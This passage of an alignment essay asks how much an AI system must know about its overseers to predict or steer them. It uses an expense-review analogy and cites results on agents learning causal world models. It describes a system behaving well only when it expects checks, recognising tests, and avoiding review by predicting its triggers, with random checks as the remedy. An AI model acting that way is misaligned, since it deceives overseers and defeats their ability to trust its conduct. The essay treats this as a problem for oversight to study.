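A program needs more information to predict what the reviewer will conclude, such as what the reviewer has already seen, what counts as a valid receipt and which explanations are plausible. Most of this is about the reviewer's beliefs and the rules of the job. Two reviewers with very different politics and ambitions would probably reach the same verdict on a receipt with the wrong date.

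The reviewer's reasons for caring become important when no rule covers a claim. Suppose someone claims for an extra night in a hotel because a colleague fell ill and needed company. If no past claim resembles this one, the £100 pattern doesn't help. A person who knows the reviewer wants to prevent fraud, but also wants the company to treat people decently, can still make a good guess. Even then, they need to know only the values that bear on the case, not the reviewer's religion or taste in music.

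### Do unfamiliar situations force a richer model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a mathematical result on a closely related question. Any agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes in its conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is the difference between the agent's results and the best possible results. To keep doing well on expense claims after the company raises the limit or hires a new reviewer, the program has to represent what causes a second look, not just that large dinners tend to get one.

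In *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals in one environment must have learned roughly how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. But an agent that optimizes only the immediate result can be optimal without this information, which fits a feed that ranks posts by the next reaction. Even an agent with many long-term goals needn't have learned which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It might predict that a reviewer will be worried and will ask a question, but not have learned whether the worry prompts the question.

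In these earlier proofs, the agent receives a label for the task or setting it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label, so the agent has to work out its situation from its own history, and anything it learns about that situation must be in its memory. This is closer to the position of an AI that meets a new overseer without being told about them. The paper also examines when someone else could decode this information from the agent's memory, which would help people find out what an AI knows about them.

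The theorems apply to agents that do well across a wide range of situations or goals. A system that steers people only in familiar situations doesn't need to do that. A model of what causes an overseer's reactions also isn't necessarily a model of the overseer's values. Gorman and Armstrong showed that different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. A system may therefore be able to predict the behaviour without separating the values from the mistakes.

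Reactions are harder to separate from values when they result from careful scrutiny. Suppose a system has to predict how an overseer will judge its conduct after the overseer has spent a week studying the complete logs and discussing them with colleagues. Predicting that reaction is very close to predicting what the overseer would endorse on reflection. A system that could reliably steer people in ways that passed such a review would need information about their values, at least on the matter under review.

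A system needs much less information about its overseers to avoid a review than to pass one. It only has to predict what would trigger the review, and the trigger can be as simple as a price limit. Random checks remove this shortcut, because nothing about a claim predicts whether the reviewer will examine it. A system therefore needs more information to steer an overseer who checks carefully at random than one who checks just as carefully but only when something seems odd.

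### Knowing values without being moved by them

Even if scrutiny forced a system to learn what its overseers value, that knowledge would give it no reason to care about those values. An embezzler may understand exactly what the auditors worry about and treat their concerns as obstacles. Similarly, better predictions about X's users wouldn't change the weights in X's ranking formula.

A system that is moved by an objection gives it weight even when nobody will check. Suppose two systems both know that their overseer would object to a misleading summary. One never writes misleading summaries, and the other avoids them only when the overseer is likely to check the summary against the records. Both have the same information about the overseer's values, and they behave identically under careful supervision. To tell them apart, the overseer needs evidence of how they act when they expect no one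 to check, which is harder to get from a system that recognises tests.

Knowledge of people's values is still useful to a developer who wants a system to act on those values. Unlike a ranker without that knowledge, a system that can predict what an overseer would object to could warn the overseer about it. But the same ability can be used to help or harm people. Vendrov and Nixon point out that a recommender able to reduce anger can also increase it, and that one able to support users' long-term goals could become deeply embedded in their lives.

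They also saw a danger in making feeds considerate and reliable, because people might then grow less sceptical of AI in general and hand over more important decisions to it. The methods that had worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems, when fewer people were checking.
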